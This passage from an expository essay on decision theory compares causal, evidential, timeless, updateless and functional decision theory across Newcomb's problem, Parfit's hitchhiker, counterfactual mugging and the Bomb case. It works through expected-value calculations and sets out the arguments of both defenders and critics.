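where o1, o2 and so on are the possible outcomes.

None of this requires backward causation. Yudkowsky says that a decision *determines* the contents of the box but does not *change* them, since the box is never first empty and then full. He illustrates this with Martin Gardner's variant of the problem, in which the box is transparent and holds a slip of paper with a large number on it. You win the million if the number is prime, and the predictor has chosen a prime only if it expects you to take one box. You cannot test whether the number is prime. Gardner thought it obvious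 that no act of will could make a composite number prime. Yudkowsky agrees, and adds that no act of will can change your own decision either, if changing it means that it is first one thing and then another. Your decision still determines whether the predictor wrote down a prime or a composite number.

The six steps leave parts of the procedure unspecified. Yudkowsky puts off the formal algorithm because he wants to add steps related to Richard Jeffrey's idea of ratifiability, which is roughly that a choice should still look best once you are sure you are going to make it. The paper ends without giving the algorithm. Step 2 also depends on judgement because, as Altair acknowledges, there is no algorithm yet for deciding where the logical nodes go or what probabilities to attach to them. In step 3, the agent supposes that a fixed computation has an output it may not in fact have, and some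 critics doubt that this is coherent.

### Newcomb's problem at 99% accuracy

Setting the node to "one box" gives a 99% chance that the opaque box is full, and setting it to "both boxes" gives a 1% chance. EDT uses the same probabilities, so the totals are again $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both. TDT therefore takes one box. The two theories agree because the correlation between the choice and the contents runs entirely through the output node, so learning that the agent takes one box raises the probability of a full box as much as setting the node does.

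The agreement depends on how the predictor works. Wells's predictor scans the brain for a neural property. If that property merely tends to accompany one-boxing, and the scan does not follow the agent's reasoning to its conclusion, the diagram has no arrow from the output to the prediction. The box is then equally likely to be full whichever output the agent produces, so TDT takes both boxes, even if this predictor's record is as good as the other predictor's. A timeless agent therefore needs some view about why the predictor is accurate.

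She does not need to be confident that the prediction tracks her computation. Let q be her probability that it does, and suppose that otherwise it tracks only a trait. One-boxing gains $979,000 over two-boxing in the first case and loses $1,000 in the second, so it is better whenever q is above 1,000/980,000, or about one in a thousand.

Yudkowsky also argues that holding the probability of a full box fixed can lead a causal agent into bad bets. Suppose the predictor has filled the box in 63 of the last 100 games, so the agent estimates a 63% chance that it is full now. She is offered a third button, which takes both boxes and also bets $100 that the opaque box is full, returning $500 if she wins. At 63% the bet is worth 0.63 × $500 − $100 = $215, so she presses the button. But against a 99% accurate predictor, someone who takes both boxes has only a 1% chance of finding the million, and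 the bet loses $95 on average. She can avoid the mistake by noticing which way she is leaning and lowering her estimate before she decides. Yudkowsky objects that she must then know her decision in advance to choose well.

### The chewing-gum case

In the diagram for this case, arrows run from the gene to both the choice and the abscesses, and from the choice to the abscesses. No arrow runs from the output of the agent's computation to the gene, because no one assigned the genes by predicting who would chew.

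Setting the node to "chew" therefore leaves the agent's probability of carrying the gene unchanged. The calculation is then the same as in CDT, and a TDT agent chews. If that probability is one half, the risk of death is 48.5% with chewing and 55% without. The correlation between gum and abscesses that deters the evidential agent comes from the gene, which is causally upstream of the choice, so neither CDT nor TDT counts it when evaluating an intervention on that choice.

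It is unclear how a gene could influence a choice that people make by reasoning about this study. If every reader followed CDT, they would all chew, so chewing would not be evidence that a reader had the gene. Yudkowsky therefore supposes that the gene determines which of two decision procedures a brain runs, one that outputs "chew" in carriers and one that outputs "abstain" in everyone else. In that population, 89% of chewers and 11% of abstainers die, which is close to the study's headline figures.

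The gene determines which procedure a brain carries out, but it has no effect on what either procedure outputs, just as choosing which numbers to type into a calculator has no effect on what 678 times 987 is. An evidential agent who thinks "if I abstained, I would probably not have the gene" imagines her own output changing while other carriers, who run the same procedure, keep chewing gum. A timeless agent imagines all the carriers' outputs changing together. If their procedure had output "abstain", every carrier would have abstained, 99% of them would have died, and avoiding gum would no longer have been a sign of health.

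This gives a more exact answer to Nozick, who asked what distinguishes Newcomb's problem from the medical cases. In the diagrams, the output of the agent's reasoning has an arrow to the prediction but not to the gene. Gibbard and Harper, who thought the cases had the same structure, were comparing diagrams without a node for that output. A causal theorist can accept this difference and still deny that it gives anyone a reason to leave the $1,000.

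### A Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect, without communicating. Altair suggests using the numbers 1 to 4 as the utilities:

| Your payoff | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 | 1 |
| You defect | 4 | 2 |

The other player's payoffs mirror yours. Defecting gets you 1 more in each column, so a CDT agent defects. Two CDT agents who play each other get 2 each, but would get 3 each if both cooperated.

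Now suppose you play the game only once, against an exact copy of you who has the same information. The timeless diagram has one output node with an arrow to each player's act. If the output is "cooperate", you both cooperate and you get 3. If it is "defect", you both defect and you get 2. The payoffs of 4 and 1 cannot occur, because they would require the same computation to produce two different outputs. A TDT agent therefore cooperates.

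Most opponents are not copies. Let r be the probability that the other player makes the same choice as you because their reasoning mirrors yours, whichever choice that is. Cooperating is worth 3r + (1 − r) = 1 + 2r, and defecting is worth 2r + 4(1 − r) = 4 − 2r. Cooperation is better only if r is above 0.75, so with these payoffs a vague feeling that the other player thinks much as you do is not enough to justify cooperating.

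A timeless agent also defects against someone who will always cooperate, because no arrow connects their choices and defecting scores 4 points while cooperating scores 3. Altair contrasts this with a program that reads its opponent's source code and cooperates if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate. Like TDT, this program cooperates with itself, but it also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, and so scores one point less than it would by defecting.

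The argument for cooperating with someone who reasons as you do is older than TDT. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made it in magazine columns in 1983, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter, 1985), and called this way of thinking *superrationality*. He argued that in a symmetric game, reasoning that leads one rational player to cooperate will lead the others to cooperate too, so each player should compare the outcome if everyone cooperates with the outcome if everyone defects.

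Hofstadter denied that this is a belief in magic, though it can sound as if one player's choice reached into the other's mind. The LessWrong post *Hofstadter's Superrationality* quotes his reply that "Whatever I do, so will everyone else do" is just "a statement of faith that reasoning is universal", at least among rational thinkers. The post calls this insight the core of TDT, and Altair also names superrationality as Yudkowsky's inspiration.

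TDT requires less faith than Hofstadter's argument. He relied on a general claim about rational people, whereas a timeless agent estimates how closely each opponent's reasoning matches her own. TDT also applies to Newcomb's problem, where the predictor is not a second player in a symmetric game.

Game theorists have since formalized superrationality. Fourny (2017) calls the superrational outcomes of symmetric games "Hofstadter equilibria" and proves that they all meet two conditions that Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass set out in 2013 for players who assume their strategies depend on one another. This makes Hofstadter's idea a special case of a more general theory.

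### Would other agents turn themselves into timeless ones?

Yudkowsky's most ambitious argument for TDT appeals to his opponents' own standards. He calls an agent *reflectively inconsistent* if she wishes she had a different decision procedure. He argues that causal and evidential agents are often reflectively inconsistent, and that if they could rewrite themselves, they would choose to imitate a timeless agent on a large class of problems.

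If a causal agent expects to meet Newcomb's predictor tomorrow, she can rewrite herself today as a one-boxer. The predictor will then examine a one-boxer, and she can expect $990,000, compared with $11,000 if she stays as she is. Because the rewrite causes the better result, CDT itself recommends it. If she doesn't know which problem is coming, Yudkowsky suggests the general rule of doing what Gloria would do on any problem where the payoff depends only on decisions.

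He invents a problem called Newcomb's Soda for evidential agents. A clinical trial gives you one of two sodas at random, without telling you which. The first creates an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream and the second a desire for vanilla. You then choose one of the two ice creams. Everyone who drank the first soda later receives $1,000,000, and everyone who eats vanilla ice cream receives $1,000. In the past, 90% of those who ate each flavour had drunk the soda that creates a desire for it.

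| Expected value on EDT | Eat chocolate | Eat vanilla |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding in front of the ice cream | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| Committing before drinking the soda | $500,000 | $501,000 |

An evidential agent facing the ice cream eats chocolate, because choosing it is favorable evidence about which soda she drank. Before the trial, she would rather commit to vanilla, because her commitment is no evidence about the upcoming random assignment. TDT eats vanilla without any commitment, because the soda is not downstream of the output node. Yudkowsky tried both problems on four friends who had not heard of Newcomb's problem. Three of them took one box, and all three settled on vanilla, though one said chocolate first.

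A causal agent may even pay to avoid learning the truth. Suppose the predictor never errs, but 10% of the time waits to see the choice before filling the box. An agent who does not know whether the predictor will wait takes one box, because she has a 10% chance of causing the million, and she gets $1,000,000 either way. Before the predictor acts, a friend offers to tell her whether it will wait. There is a 90% chance she would hear that the predictor moves first, in which case she would take both boxes and get $1,000. Her average would be 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $100,900. By her own reckoning, she should pay up to $899,100 not to be told. Yudkowsky considers this a terrible sign in a theory of choice.

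These arguments show that causal and evidential agents would often want to change, but it is less clear that they would change into timeless agents. Suppose a causal agent can rewrite herself on Monday and will face two predictors on Wednesday. The first will examine her on Tuesday. The second examined her on Sunday and has already filled its box or left it empty. The rewrite can affect what the first predictor finds, so she should arrange to take one box from it. It can no longer affect the second predictor's box, so by her present standards she should arrange to take both boxes there. The resulting agent is neither causal nor timeless, because she one-boxes only when the predictor's information about her comes from after the rewrite. If the second predictor foresaw this on Sunday, it left its box empty, and she gets only $1,000 there.

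Yudkowsky sees part of this difficulty. He notes that a causal agent might prefer some third procedure to both her old one and a simple patch for Newcomb's problem. He also stages an argument between a one-boxer and a causal agent who must choose on behalf of the whole Earth, where the million is replaced by a device that could deflect an approaching black hole. The causal agent agrees that it would have been better to adopt a different procedure in advance, and better to be someone who switches at the last minute. But the predictor has already acted, so the agent sees no point in switching now. Yudkowsky admits that the one-boxer needed to reach him before the predictor did. The general rule of doing what Gloria would do goes further than CDT can justify, since it also covers predictors who have already made their predictions.

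Evidential agents have a similar limit. Once an evidential agent has drunk the soda, deciding to commit to vanilla may itself be evidence that she drank the vanilla soda, in which case she will not want to commit. In the chewing-gum case, she either had the gene or lacked it before she could decide anything. If resolving to chew is as much evidence of the gene as chewing is, EDT never recommends making that resolution.

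An agent can also decline to change because she values her way of deciding for its own sake. Yudkowsky calls such an agent only trivially consistent. For agents who care only about results, his argument shows that CDT and EDT are unstable, and that those who change how they decide often move towards TDT's choices, but it gives them no reason to adopt TDT in full.

### Where the theory stops

TDT has its own instability because a timeless agent updates on everything she has observed before she compares outputs. This does no harm in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, where nothing she has seen reveals what is in the opaque box. But if both boxes are transparent and she sees the million, she assigns probability 1 to its being there, whichever output she considers. She therefore takes both boxes for $1,001,000 rather than one for $1,000,000. A predictor who foresees this will usually have left out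 the million, so she will usually get only $1,000.

In the 2010 paper, Yudkowsky held that any reflectively consistent theory must leave the $1,000 even when the boxes are transparent, but his 2013 classification puts this case among those TDT can't handle. A timeless agent who knew she would face transparent boxes would pay for a blindfold, much as the causal agent paid her friend to keep quiet. To do without the blindfold, she would have to stick to the response that looked best before she saw the money.

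## How updateless and functional decision theory choose a policy

Parfit's hitchhiker, once he reaches town, is in the same position as an agent who sees the million in a transparent box. Each has already benefited because someone expected them to give up money, and giving it up now would only leave them poorer.

Updateless decision theory (UDT) and functional decision theory (FDT) still recommend the costly choice because their agent uses an observation to identify which part of her policy she is carrying out, not to rule out possibilities. She judges that part by its results across all the situations that seemed possible before she looked.

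### Dai's original theory

The computer engineer Wei Dai set out the idea in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a LessWrong post that did not yet use the name UDT. He describes the agent as a program, S, that takes an input X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and returns an output Y. The world is another program, which runs S at one or more points. In Newcomb's problem it runs S twice on the same input, once inside the predictor's forecast and once when the agent acts. An agent unsure what the world is like considers many world programs and assigns each a probability.

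When S receives X, it takes each possible output in turn and works out how the world programs would run if S returned that output for X. This covers programs that contain S itself and programs that contain some other procedure that always gives the same answers. S then returns the output Y with the highest value of

EU(Y) = P(E1 if Y) × U(E1) + P(E2 if Y) × U(E2) + …

where E1, E2 and so on are possible complete histories of the world programs. Dai assigns the job of estimating these probabilities to a "mathematical intuition" that he does not specify, and he calls the problem of supplying one open.

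The agent in this procedure still takes evidence into account, even though it never deletes the worlds that conflict with X. Dai shows this with an urn that holds five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the program states a probability that the next ball is red, and it scores better the more probability it gave to the colour that appears. If the first two balls are red, the program receives the input "red, red". Its answer to that input affects its score only in the orderings that begin with two reds. All other orderings contribute the same amount whatever it answers, so they don't affect which answer is best. The best answer is therefore 3/8, the same as ordinary updating gives.

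Updating and not updating lead to different choices only when an agent's output for one input affects what happens in worlds where she receives another input. This seldom happens without predictors or copies of the agent. It does happen when a predictor predicts what she would do if she saw a full box, and leaves the box empty because of that prediction.

### Choosing the whole policy at once

Dai revised the theory in February 2010. In a comment under *UDT1.01* (2024), a post that reviews this history, he explains that he had often described UDT as finding the best complete function from inputs to outputs, but his rule found the best output for one input at a time. He had assumed this would produce the best function, until he found an apparent counterexample.

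In the counterexample, two identical agents receive different inputs, say 1 and 2, and win only if one outputs A and the other outputs B. To evaluate A, the agent with number 1 has to know what the other agent will do, which the original rule doesn't specify. If she assumes that their outputs always match, both options lose. If she treats the other's output as a coin toss, the options tie, and if both agents break ties by choosing A, they lose. The revised rule instead compares four complete policies, two of which win: "A on 1, B on 2" and "B on 1, A on 2". If both agents break the tie alphabetically, they choose "A on 1, B on 2", and each gives the output that policy assigns to her number.

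*UDT1.01* treats the agent's selves in different situations as players in a game who all want the same thing. Even without ties, such players can get stuck in a poor arrangement. Suppose a predictor tosses a coin, shows you the result and has you choose A or B. You get $10 if you would choose A on both results, $100 if you would choose B on both, and nothing otherwise. If you expect to choose A on tails, A is better on heads, and the same holds with the sides swapped. An agent who optimises one response at a time can therefore get stuck at $10, while one who compares whole policies gets $100.

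McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states the revised rule formally. For every policy f, the agent calculates

EU(f) = M(f, E1) × U(E1) + M(f, E2) × U(E2) + …

where M(f, E) is the probability that her mathematical intuition gives to the history E if she follows f. She picks the policy f* with the highest total and, on receiving input X, returns f*(X). Because the choice of f* does not depend on X, she could make it before observing anything and never repeat the calculation. Writers on the subject call the original theory UDT1.0 and the revision UDT1.1.

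The revision takes a great deal of computation. With two possible observations at each step and two acts to choose from, an agent who acts ten times has to prepare for 1,023 histories. That gives her 2^1,023 policies to compare, a number with 308 digits. She also has to start with an account of how the world would respond to each policy. *UDT1.01* points out that this account already contains all the information an ordinary agent would learn along the way, with no explanation of how that information got there.

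### The rule of functional decision theory

FDT keeps the main device of TDT, a graph with a node for the output of the agent's own reasoning. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that two physical systems *subjunctively depend* on a function when both compute it. Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe writes down whatever a calculator in Paris displays, her notes depend on its output both causally and subjunctively, because she would have written something else if the output had been different. If the Paris calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colours do not depend on each other in either sense. TDT had already used the same distinction to separate the predictor from the chewing-gum gene.

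The rule itself is

FDT(P, G, x) = the act a that maximises E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

Here P is the probability distribution that represents the agent's beliefs, and G is the graph of what depends on what, including subjunctive dependence. The agent's observations are x, V is the utility of the outcome, and E is expected value. FDT(P, G, x) appears on both sides. On the right it only labels a node in the agent's model, and she can label the answer she is about to compute without already knowing it, so the definition is not circular.

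In the same notation, causal decision theory is

CDT(P, G, x) = the act a that maximises E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)

FDT differs from CDT in two ways. Like TDT, it sets the output of the decision function instead of the physical act. It also drops CDT's condition OBS = x, which discards every possibility that conflicts with what the agent has seen. TDT keeps this condition, at least as Yudkowsky described its limits in 2013. In FDT, the observation x affects only which node the agent sets. She sets FDT(P, G, full) if she sees a full box and FDT(P, G, empty) if she sees an empty one.

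Yudkowsky and Soares actually prefer another version of FDT, which they mention only in footnotes. It has a single node for the agent's entire policy π:

- Find the policy π that maximises E(V | do(FDT(P, G) = π)).
- Perform the act that π assigns to x.

They use the simpler act version in the main text because, as far as they can tell, the two differ only in dilemmas with several agents. The act version corresponds to UDT1.0 and the policy version to UDT1.1. FDT still differs from UDT in how the agent works out the consequences of an output. Dai leaves this to mathematical intuition, while an FDT agent reads the consequences off the graph G, which it must already have. Nobody yet knows how to construct this graph in general.

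### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

Yudkowsky and Soares take the transparent version of Newcomb's problem from Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006). The predictor puts the million in the second box only if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 on seeing both boxes full. At 99% accuracy, the four possible policies have these expected values:

| If the box is full | If the box is empty | Expected value |
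|---|---|---|
| Leave the $1,000 | Take the $1,000 | $990,010 |
| Leave the $1,000 | Leave the $1,000 | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take the $1,000 | $11,000 |
| Take both | Leave the $1,000 | $10,010 |

UDT1.1 and the policy version of FDT choose the top row. The agent takes the $1,000 when the box is empty because the predictor forecasts only what she does when the box is full.

The act version leads to the same choice, but less directly. The agent sees a full box, so she sets the node that represents how she responds to a full box. Let q be the probability that she would take the $1,000 if the box were empty.

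- If the output is "leave the $1,000", there is a 99% chance that the predictor filled the box. If it made a mistake, the box is empty and her response to an empty box takes over. The total is $990,000 + $10q.
- If the output is "take both", there is a 99% chance that the box is empty, and again her response to an empty box takes over. Only in the remaining 1% of cases does she collect $1,001,000. The total is $10,010 + $990q. (The paper misprints the $10,010.)

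Leaving the $1,000 has a much higher expected value for any q. Strangely, she assigns a 99% chance to the box being empty if she takes both boxes, even though she can see that it is full. One expected-value formula in the paper includes the condition OBS = full. The calculations that follow omit this condition, and they have to, because including it would put taking both boxes $1,000 ahead.

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that most people think it rational to take both boxes here. They reply that causal and evidential agents would commit in advance to taking only one box if they could, and that an agent who predictably acts as if she had made that commitment gets the same benefit without any preparation. This reply persuades only those who think a plan worth making is also worth carrying out. The causal theorist Simon Burgess, like Joyce, accepts that a rational agent may want to commit herself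 beforehand and still be right to take both boxes later. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, also calls it rational to take both boxes.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

In the version of the hitchhiker's story in *Functional Decision Theory*, the driver wants $1,000 on arrival, cannot enforce the deal and detects lies with 99% accuracy. Dying in the desert is as bad as losing $1,000,000. Once in town, a causal agent sees no benefit in paying. An evidential agent also refuses, because she already knows she is safe and learning that she was $1,000 poorer would be bad news. Both can foresee in the desert that they won't pay, so neither can honestly promise to.

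A person whose policy is to pay gets a ride 99% of the time, so the policy is worth

0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990

A person whose policy is to refuse gets a ride only when the driver makes a mistake:

0.99 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000

UDT and FDT therefore have the agent pay, even though she is standing safely in town when she does it.

The two policies differ by $979,010, as do the $990,010 and $11,000 in the previous table. The differences match because the two problems are the same once $1,001,000 is subtracted from every payoff in the transparent problem. Leaving the $1,000 beside a full box then loses $1,000, like paying the driver. Taking both full boxes loses nothing, like riding for free. Finding the box empty and taking the $1,000 loses $1,000,000, like dying in the desert.

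Yet many people would pay the driver and take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people respond to whatever the story makes vivid, which is money in Newcomb's problem and death in the hitchhiker case. They also point out that refusing to pay the driver means betraying someone who saved your life. They conclude that intuitions so sensitive to presentation deserve little trust. That weakens the intuition against leaving the $1,000, but it also weakens the intuition in favour of paying, which the hitchhiker example needs to be persuasive support for FDT. A causal theorist can say that decent people pay out of gratitude, and that someone who cared only about the listed payoffs would not pay.

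It is unclear whether a TDT agent pays. The 2009 post *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* explains that a timeless agent recalculates everything that depends on her output, including the predictor's past act. If she recalculates even facts she has observed, an agent in town who supposes that she refuses must suppose that the driver left her behind, so she pays. If she instead holds fixed that she is in town, because she can see it, she refuses. Yudkowsky's remarks from 2010 and 2013 support opposite answers.

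### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes a case where recalculating the past would not help. A completely honest predictor tells you that it has tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, the predictor would have given you $10,000, but only if you were someone who would pay on tails. You knew nothing about this before the toss, and you will never meet the predictor again.

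Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. The predictor does not have to be perfect. If it is right with probability r, both for payers and for refusers, paying is the better policy whenever r is above 50.5%.

After tails, though, you gain nothing by paying. The hitchhiker who pays is at least alive because he is the kind of person who pays. If you pay the mugger, you are $100 poorer, and you would have received the $10,000 only if the coin had landed heads. *UDT1.01* distinguishes the two cases by what the choice influences. The hitchhiker's later choice affects how likely he was to end up where he is, while your choice on tails affects what you get on heads.

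CDT and EDT both recommend refusing to pay. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that both would have recommended agreeing before the toss, so their advice changes even though the agent's goals do not. TDT also recommends refusing, no matter how it treats facts downstream of the agent's output, because the coin does not depend on anything she computes and, once she has seen tails, she can no longer get the $10,000.

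A UDT agent never removes that branch. Dai models the mugging, with the sides of the coin swapped, as a short program in which the agent starts with $100. One branch of the program subtracts $100 if S pays when asked, and the other adds $10,000 if the predictor's model of S pays. The average final balance is $5,050 if S pays and $100 if it refuses. An FDT agent also pays, because setting the node for "what I do on seeing tails" leaves the probability of heads at one half.

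The post *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) describes the attitude behind this as acting as if there were no fact about which possible situation you are in until you learn which it is, and as if you were all your copies at once. But this doesn't fully explain the mugging, where the theory still has you give weight to the other result after you have learned how the coin landed.

Nesov ended his post by asking whether paying is "an example of winning", and commenters disagree about which moment to judge the decision from. One who favours paying imagines that the coin had landed the other way and the predictor tells you it would have given you $10,000, but it simulated you and you refused to pay. The commenter argues that you would certainly wish you were someone who pays, and that the only way to be such a person is to pay when asked. Another replies that the coin has already landed on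 the losing side, so the chances are no longer equal.

According to LessWrong's summary of the problem, Yudkowsky has argued that most people agree to pay if such offers are a regular part of life. This does little to settle Nesov's version, because when the offers are repeated, people who pay soon end up richer in the actual world. Nesov excluded repetition to remove that reason for paying.

A symmetrical version gives a better argument for paying. Suppose the predictor asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then gives you $10,000 if you would have paid on the other result. Someone who ignores results that did not happen refuses either way and gets nothing. Someone who pays whichever way the coin lands is certain to gain $9,900, so she doesn't have to accept a loss for the sake of an imaginary gain. But this shows only that it can be worth caring about what you would have done. In Nesov's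 version, someone who sees tails and pays ends up worse off than if she had kept the money.

The verdict also depends on which possibilities the agent considered at the start. A commenter under *Counterfactual Mugging* invented "No-mega", a being who gives $10,000 to anyone who would not have paid the mugger. If an agent is certain to meet one of the two, and the chance that it is No-mega is p, then paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and refusing is worth $10,000p. Paying is better only if p is below about one third. An agent who has just met the mugger can rule out No-mega only by updating on that meeting. If she does so but doesn't update on how the coin landed, she needs a reason for treating the two facts differently.

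UDT and FDT agents do not pay every predictor. In a case that *UDT1.01* calls XOR blackmail, your house has a 1% chance of having termites, which would cost $10,000 to fix. An honest predictor sends you a letter if exactly one of these is true: you have termites, or you will respond to the letter by sending $100. An evidential agent who receives the letter pays, because paying would prove that the house has no termites. But people who pay get the letter whenever they have no termites, so they lose an average of $199. People who refuse get it only when they do have termites, and they lose an average of $100. UDT and FDT agents refuse because a policy of paying affects when they receive the letter but not whether they have termites.

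The theories' verdicts on the three main problems are as follows:

| Problem | CDT | EDT | TDT | UDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent boxes, both full | Take both | Take both | Disputed | Leave the $1,000 | Leave the $1,000 |
| Hitchhiker, safe in town | Refuse | Refuse | Disputed | Pay | Pay |
| Counterfactual mugging, after tails | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Pay | Pay, given beliefs from before the toss |

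The act and policy versions of UDT and FDT agree in every row. The last row's qualification about beliefs also applies to UDT, because of No-mega.

### A thousand agents with serial numbers

The two versions can give different recommendations when several agents have to do different things. *FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma*, by the pseudonymous LessWrong author loops (2026), describes 1,000 identical agents who cannot communicate. Each can pay $1 to volunteer. If at least one does, everyone who did not volunteer receives $1,000,000. Volunteers receive nothing, and each agent cares only about its own payoff.

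If the agents all have the same information and no way to randomise, either everyone volunteers and loses $1 or nobody volunteers and everyone gets nothing, so under every reasonable theory they don't volunteer. Now suppose each agent learns its own serial number from 1 to 1,000. The payoffs do not change, but the agents can now follow a policy in which what they do depends on their numbers. CDT and EDT agents still don't volunteer. Agents who follow the policy version of FDT choose a policy before taking their own numbers into account, and the best policies have exactly one volunteer. Before an agent learns its number, such a policy has an expected value of just under $999,000 for it.

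There are 1,000 of these policies, one for each possible volunteer, and they are all equally good. FDT as published has no rule for breaking the tie. Agents who run exactly the same procedure will break it in the same way, so one of them volunteers and the other 999 collect the money. Agents who all follow FDT but break ties differently may fail. If agent 1 thinks the highest-numbered agent should volunteer and agent 1,000 thinks the lowest-numbered should, each expects the other to volunteer, and if nobody else does, they all get nothing.

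A commenter asks whether a good decision theory should have to pick an arbitrary direction instead of tossing a coin. Randomising would work fairly well here. If every agent volunteers with a probability of about 0.7%, there is almost always at least one volunteer, and each agent can expect roughly $992,000. That is about $7,000 less than with a shared tie-break, because around seven agents volunteer when only one is needed.

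The act version of FDT's recommendation is less clear. loops thinks that its followers would treat agents with different numbers as independent and so, like causal agents, never volunteer. But the act version does not condition on observations, and a serial number is an observation. On that reading, agent 7 considers what would happen if the response to "you are number 7" were to volunteer, while still giving itself a 99.9% chance of having some other number. If it expects no one else to volunteer, this looks like an excellent deal. If all 1,000 agents reason this way about their own numbers, they all volunteer and lose $1 each. This failure led Dai to replace UDT1.0.

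Even the policy version offers little to an agent who already knows that the tie-break will pick it to volunteer. Suppose the tie-break picks the lowest number, and agent 1 has not yet adopted FDT. If it adopts FDT, it will volunteer and lose $1. If it doesn't adopt FDT but the others still expect it to volunteer, nobody will volunteer and it will lose nothing. If the others know that it hasn't adopted FDT, they will settle on agent 2 instead, and agent 1 will collect $1,000,000. If no agent knew its number, each would want all of them to follow FDT. But once agent 1 knows its number, it has the same reason not to adopt FDT as a causal agent who first hears of FDT after the mugger's coin has landed tails.

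## Cases where functional decision theory accepts a certain loss

Someone who pays the counterfactual mugger loses $100, and the agent who volunteers on behalf of 999 others loses $1. Critics of FDT have looked for cases where the same reasoning leads to a much larger loss. The best known is Bomb, which the philosopher Will MacAskill described in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019).

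### The Bomb case

You must take one of two open boxes. The left box holds a live bomb, and if you take it you will certainly burn slowly to death. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago simulated you to predict your choice, and put a bomb in the left box if and only if she predicted you would take the right one. She errs only once in a trillion trillion predictions. She left a note saying that she predicted you would go right and so planted the bomb. You have a happy life, you are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict your behaviour again.

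CDT and EDT both recommend going right, because you can see the bomb and avoiding it costs only $100. FDT recommends going left. As with the transparent boxes, an FDT agent evaluates her response to an observation using the probabilities she had before the observation. Suppose the simulated version of you also sees a bomb and a note, and let D be the dollar loss you would consider as bad as burning to death. You would take the left box for free if you saw that it was empty, so the policies differ only in what you do when you see a bomb.

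- If your policy is to go left anyway, the predictor almost always foresees this and plants no bomb, so you pay nothing. Once in 10^24 times she is wrong and you burn to death. The policy is worth −D/10^24.
- If your policy is to go right, the predictor almost always foresees this and plants the bomb, so you pay $100. The policy is worth −$100, give or take a vanishingly small amount.

| | Go left | Go right |
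|---|---|---|
| Value of the policy before you look | −D/10^24 | −$100 |
| Value of the act once you see the bomb | −D | −$100 |

FDT maximises the value in the first row, while CDT and EDT maximise the value in the second. Even if you thought burning to death was as bad as losing a trillion dollars, the policy of going left would cost you only a trillionth of a dollar on average. FDT would recommend going right only if you thought death was worse than losing $10^26.

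MacAskill objects that this violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which you should choose the act with the highest payoff if you are certain what state the world is in and what each act would bring you. Some people think a careful reasoner is never completely certain of this. MacAskill replies that a similar principle about near-certainty would serve him just as well.

Several commenters under his post point out that Parfit's hitchhiker also violates Guaranteed Payoffs if he pays, because he is safely in town and knows it. Anyone who thinks that a purely self-interested hitchhiker should pay has therefore rejected the principle. The hitchhiker who pays does what the driver predicted, so people like him nearly always lose $1,000 and survive. But someone who goes left despite a live bomb proves the predictor wrong. People like her die in the rare cases where that happens,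 and otherwise lose nothing.

### What the simulation sees

FDT's recommendation depends on what the simulated version of you sees, which MacAskill does not specify. One commenter considers the case where the simulation sees an empty left box. Anyone would take a free, empty box, so the predictor almost always predicts "left" and plants no bomb. If you see a bomb, she has made a mistake, and your response doesn't affect how often she makes mistakes. In this version, UDT and FDT also recommend taking the right box.

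Suppose the simulation sees a bomb. You can't tell from what you see whether you are the real person or the simulation. If you are someone who goes left, the simulation always sees a bomb and the real person almost never does, so when you see one, you are almost certainly the simulation. By going left, you save the real person $100.

This makes going left less strange, but only for someone who cares what happens to the real person. The same commenter imagines someone who cares only about herself, whichever of the two she is. If she is the simulation, she will stop existing as soon as she chooses, so her choice makes no difference to her. If she is the real person, going left will kill her. She should therefore go right. UDT cannot represent this kind of selfishness, because it assigns utilities to complete histories of the world, and nothing in a history marks one of its inhabitants as "me".

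Critics can also try to remove the doubt by stipulation. In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog supposes that the simulation is not conscious, so you know you are not the simulation. But if your choice depends on knowing that you are conscious, an unconscious simulation may not predict it well. The predictor might instead use a method other than simulation, and most defenders of FDT would still recommend going left.

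### Judging a bet after it has lost

FDT's defenders mainly reply that going left is an excellent bet. In a comment on MacAskill's post, Abram Demski, who works on such theories, judges a policy by its expected utility under the probabilities that define the problem. By that standard, objecting to FDT because of Bomb is like complaining about a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in your favour because you lost it. Another commenter compares the objection to calling people fools for boarding a plane that later crashed.

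But gamblers place their bets before the dice fall, and the passengers boarded before anyone knew about the crash. In Bomb, you choose after looking in the box. A gambler who could withdraw her stake after seeing the dice would do so, and a passenger who learned at the gate that the plane would crash would not board. The comparisons work only if you should choose as though you had not yet looked in the box.

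Demski defends that assumption by arguing that anyone who poses a decision problem should have in mind a process that puts agents into it, and should judge the agents by how they do in the process as a whole. MacAskill's description includes the predictor's error rate, which implies that people who go left nearly always save $100. If the description mentioned only a bomb on the left and a charge on the right, with no predictor, FDT would recommend going right. In game-theoretic terms, Demski looks for the strategy with the best average result over the whole game, while his opponents also require every move to be the best available at the point where the player makes it.

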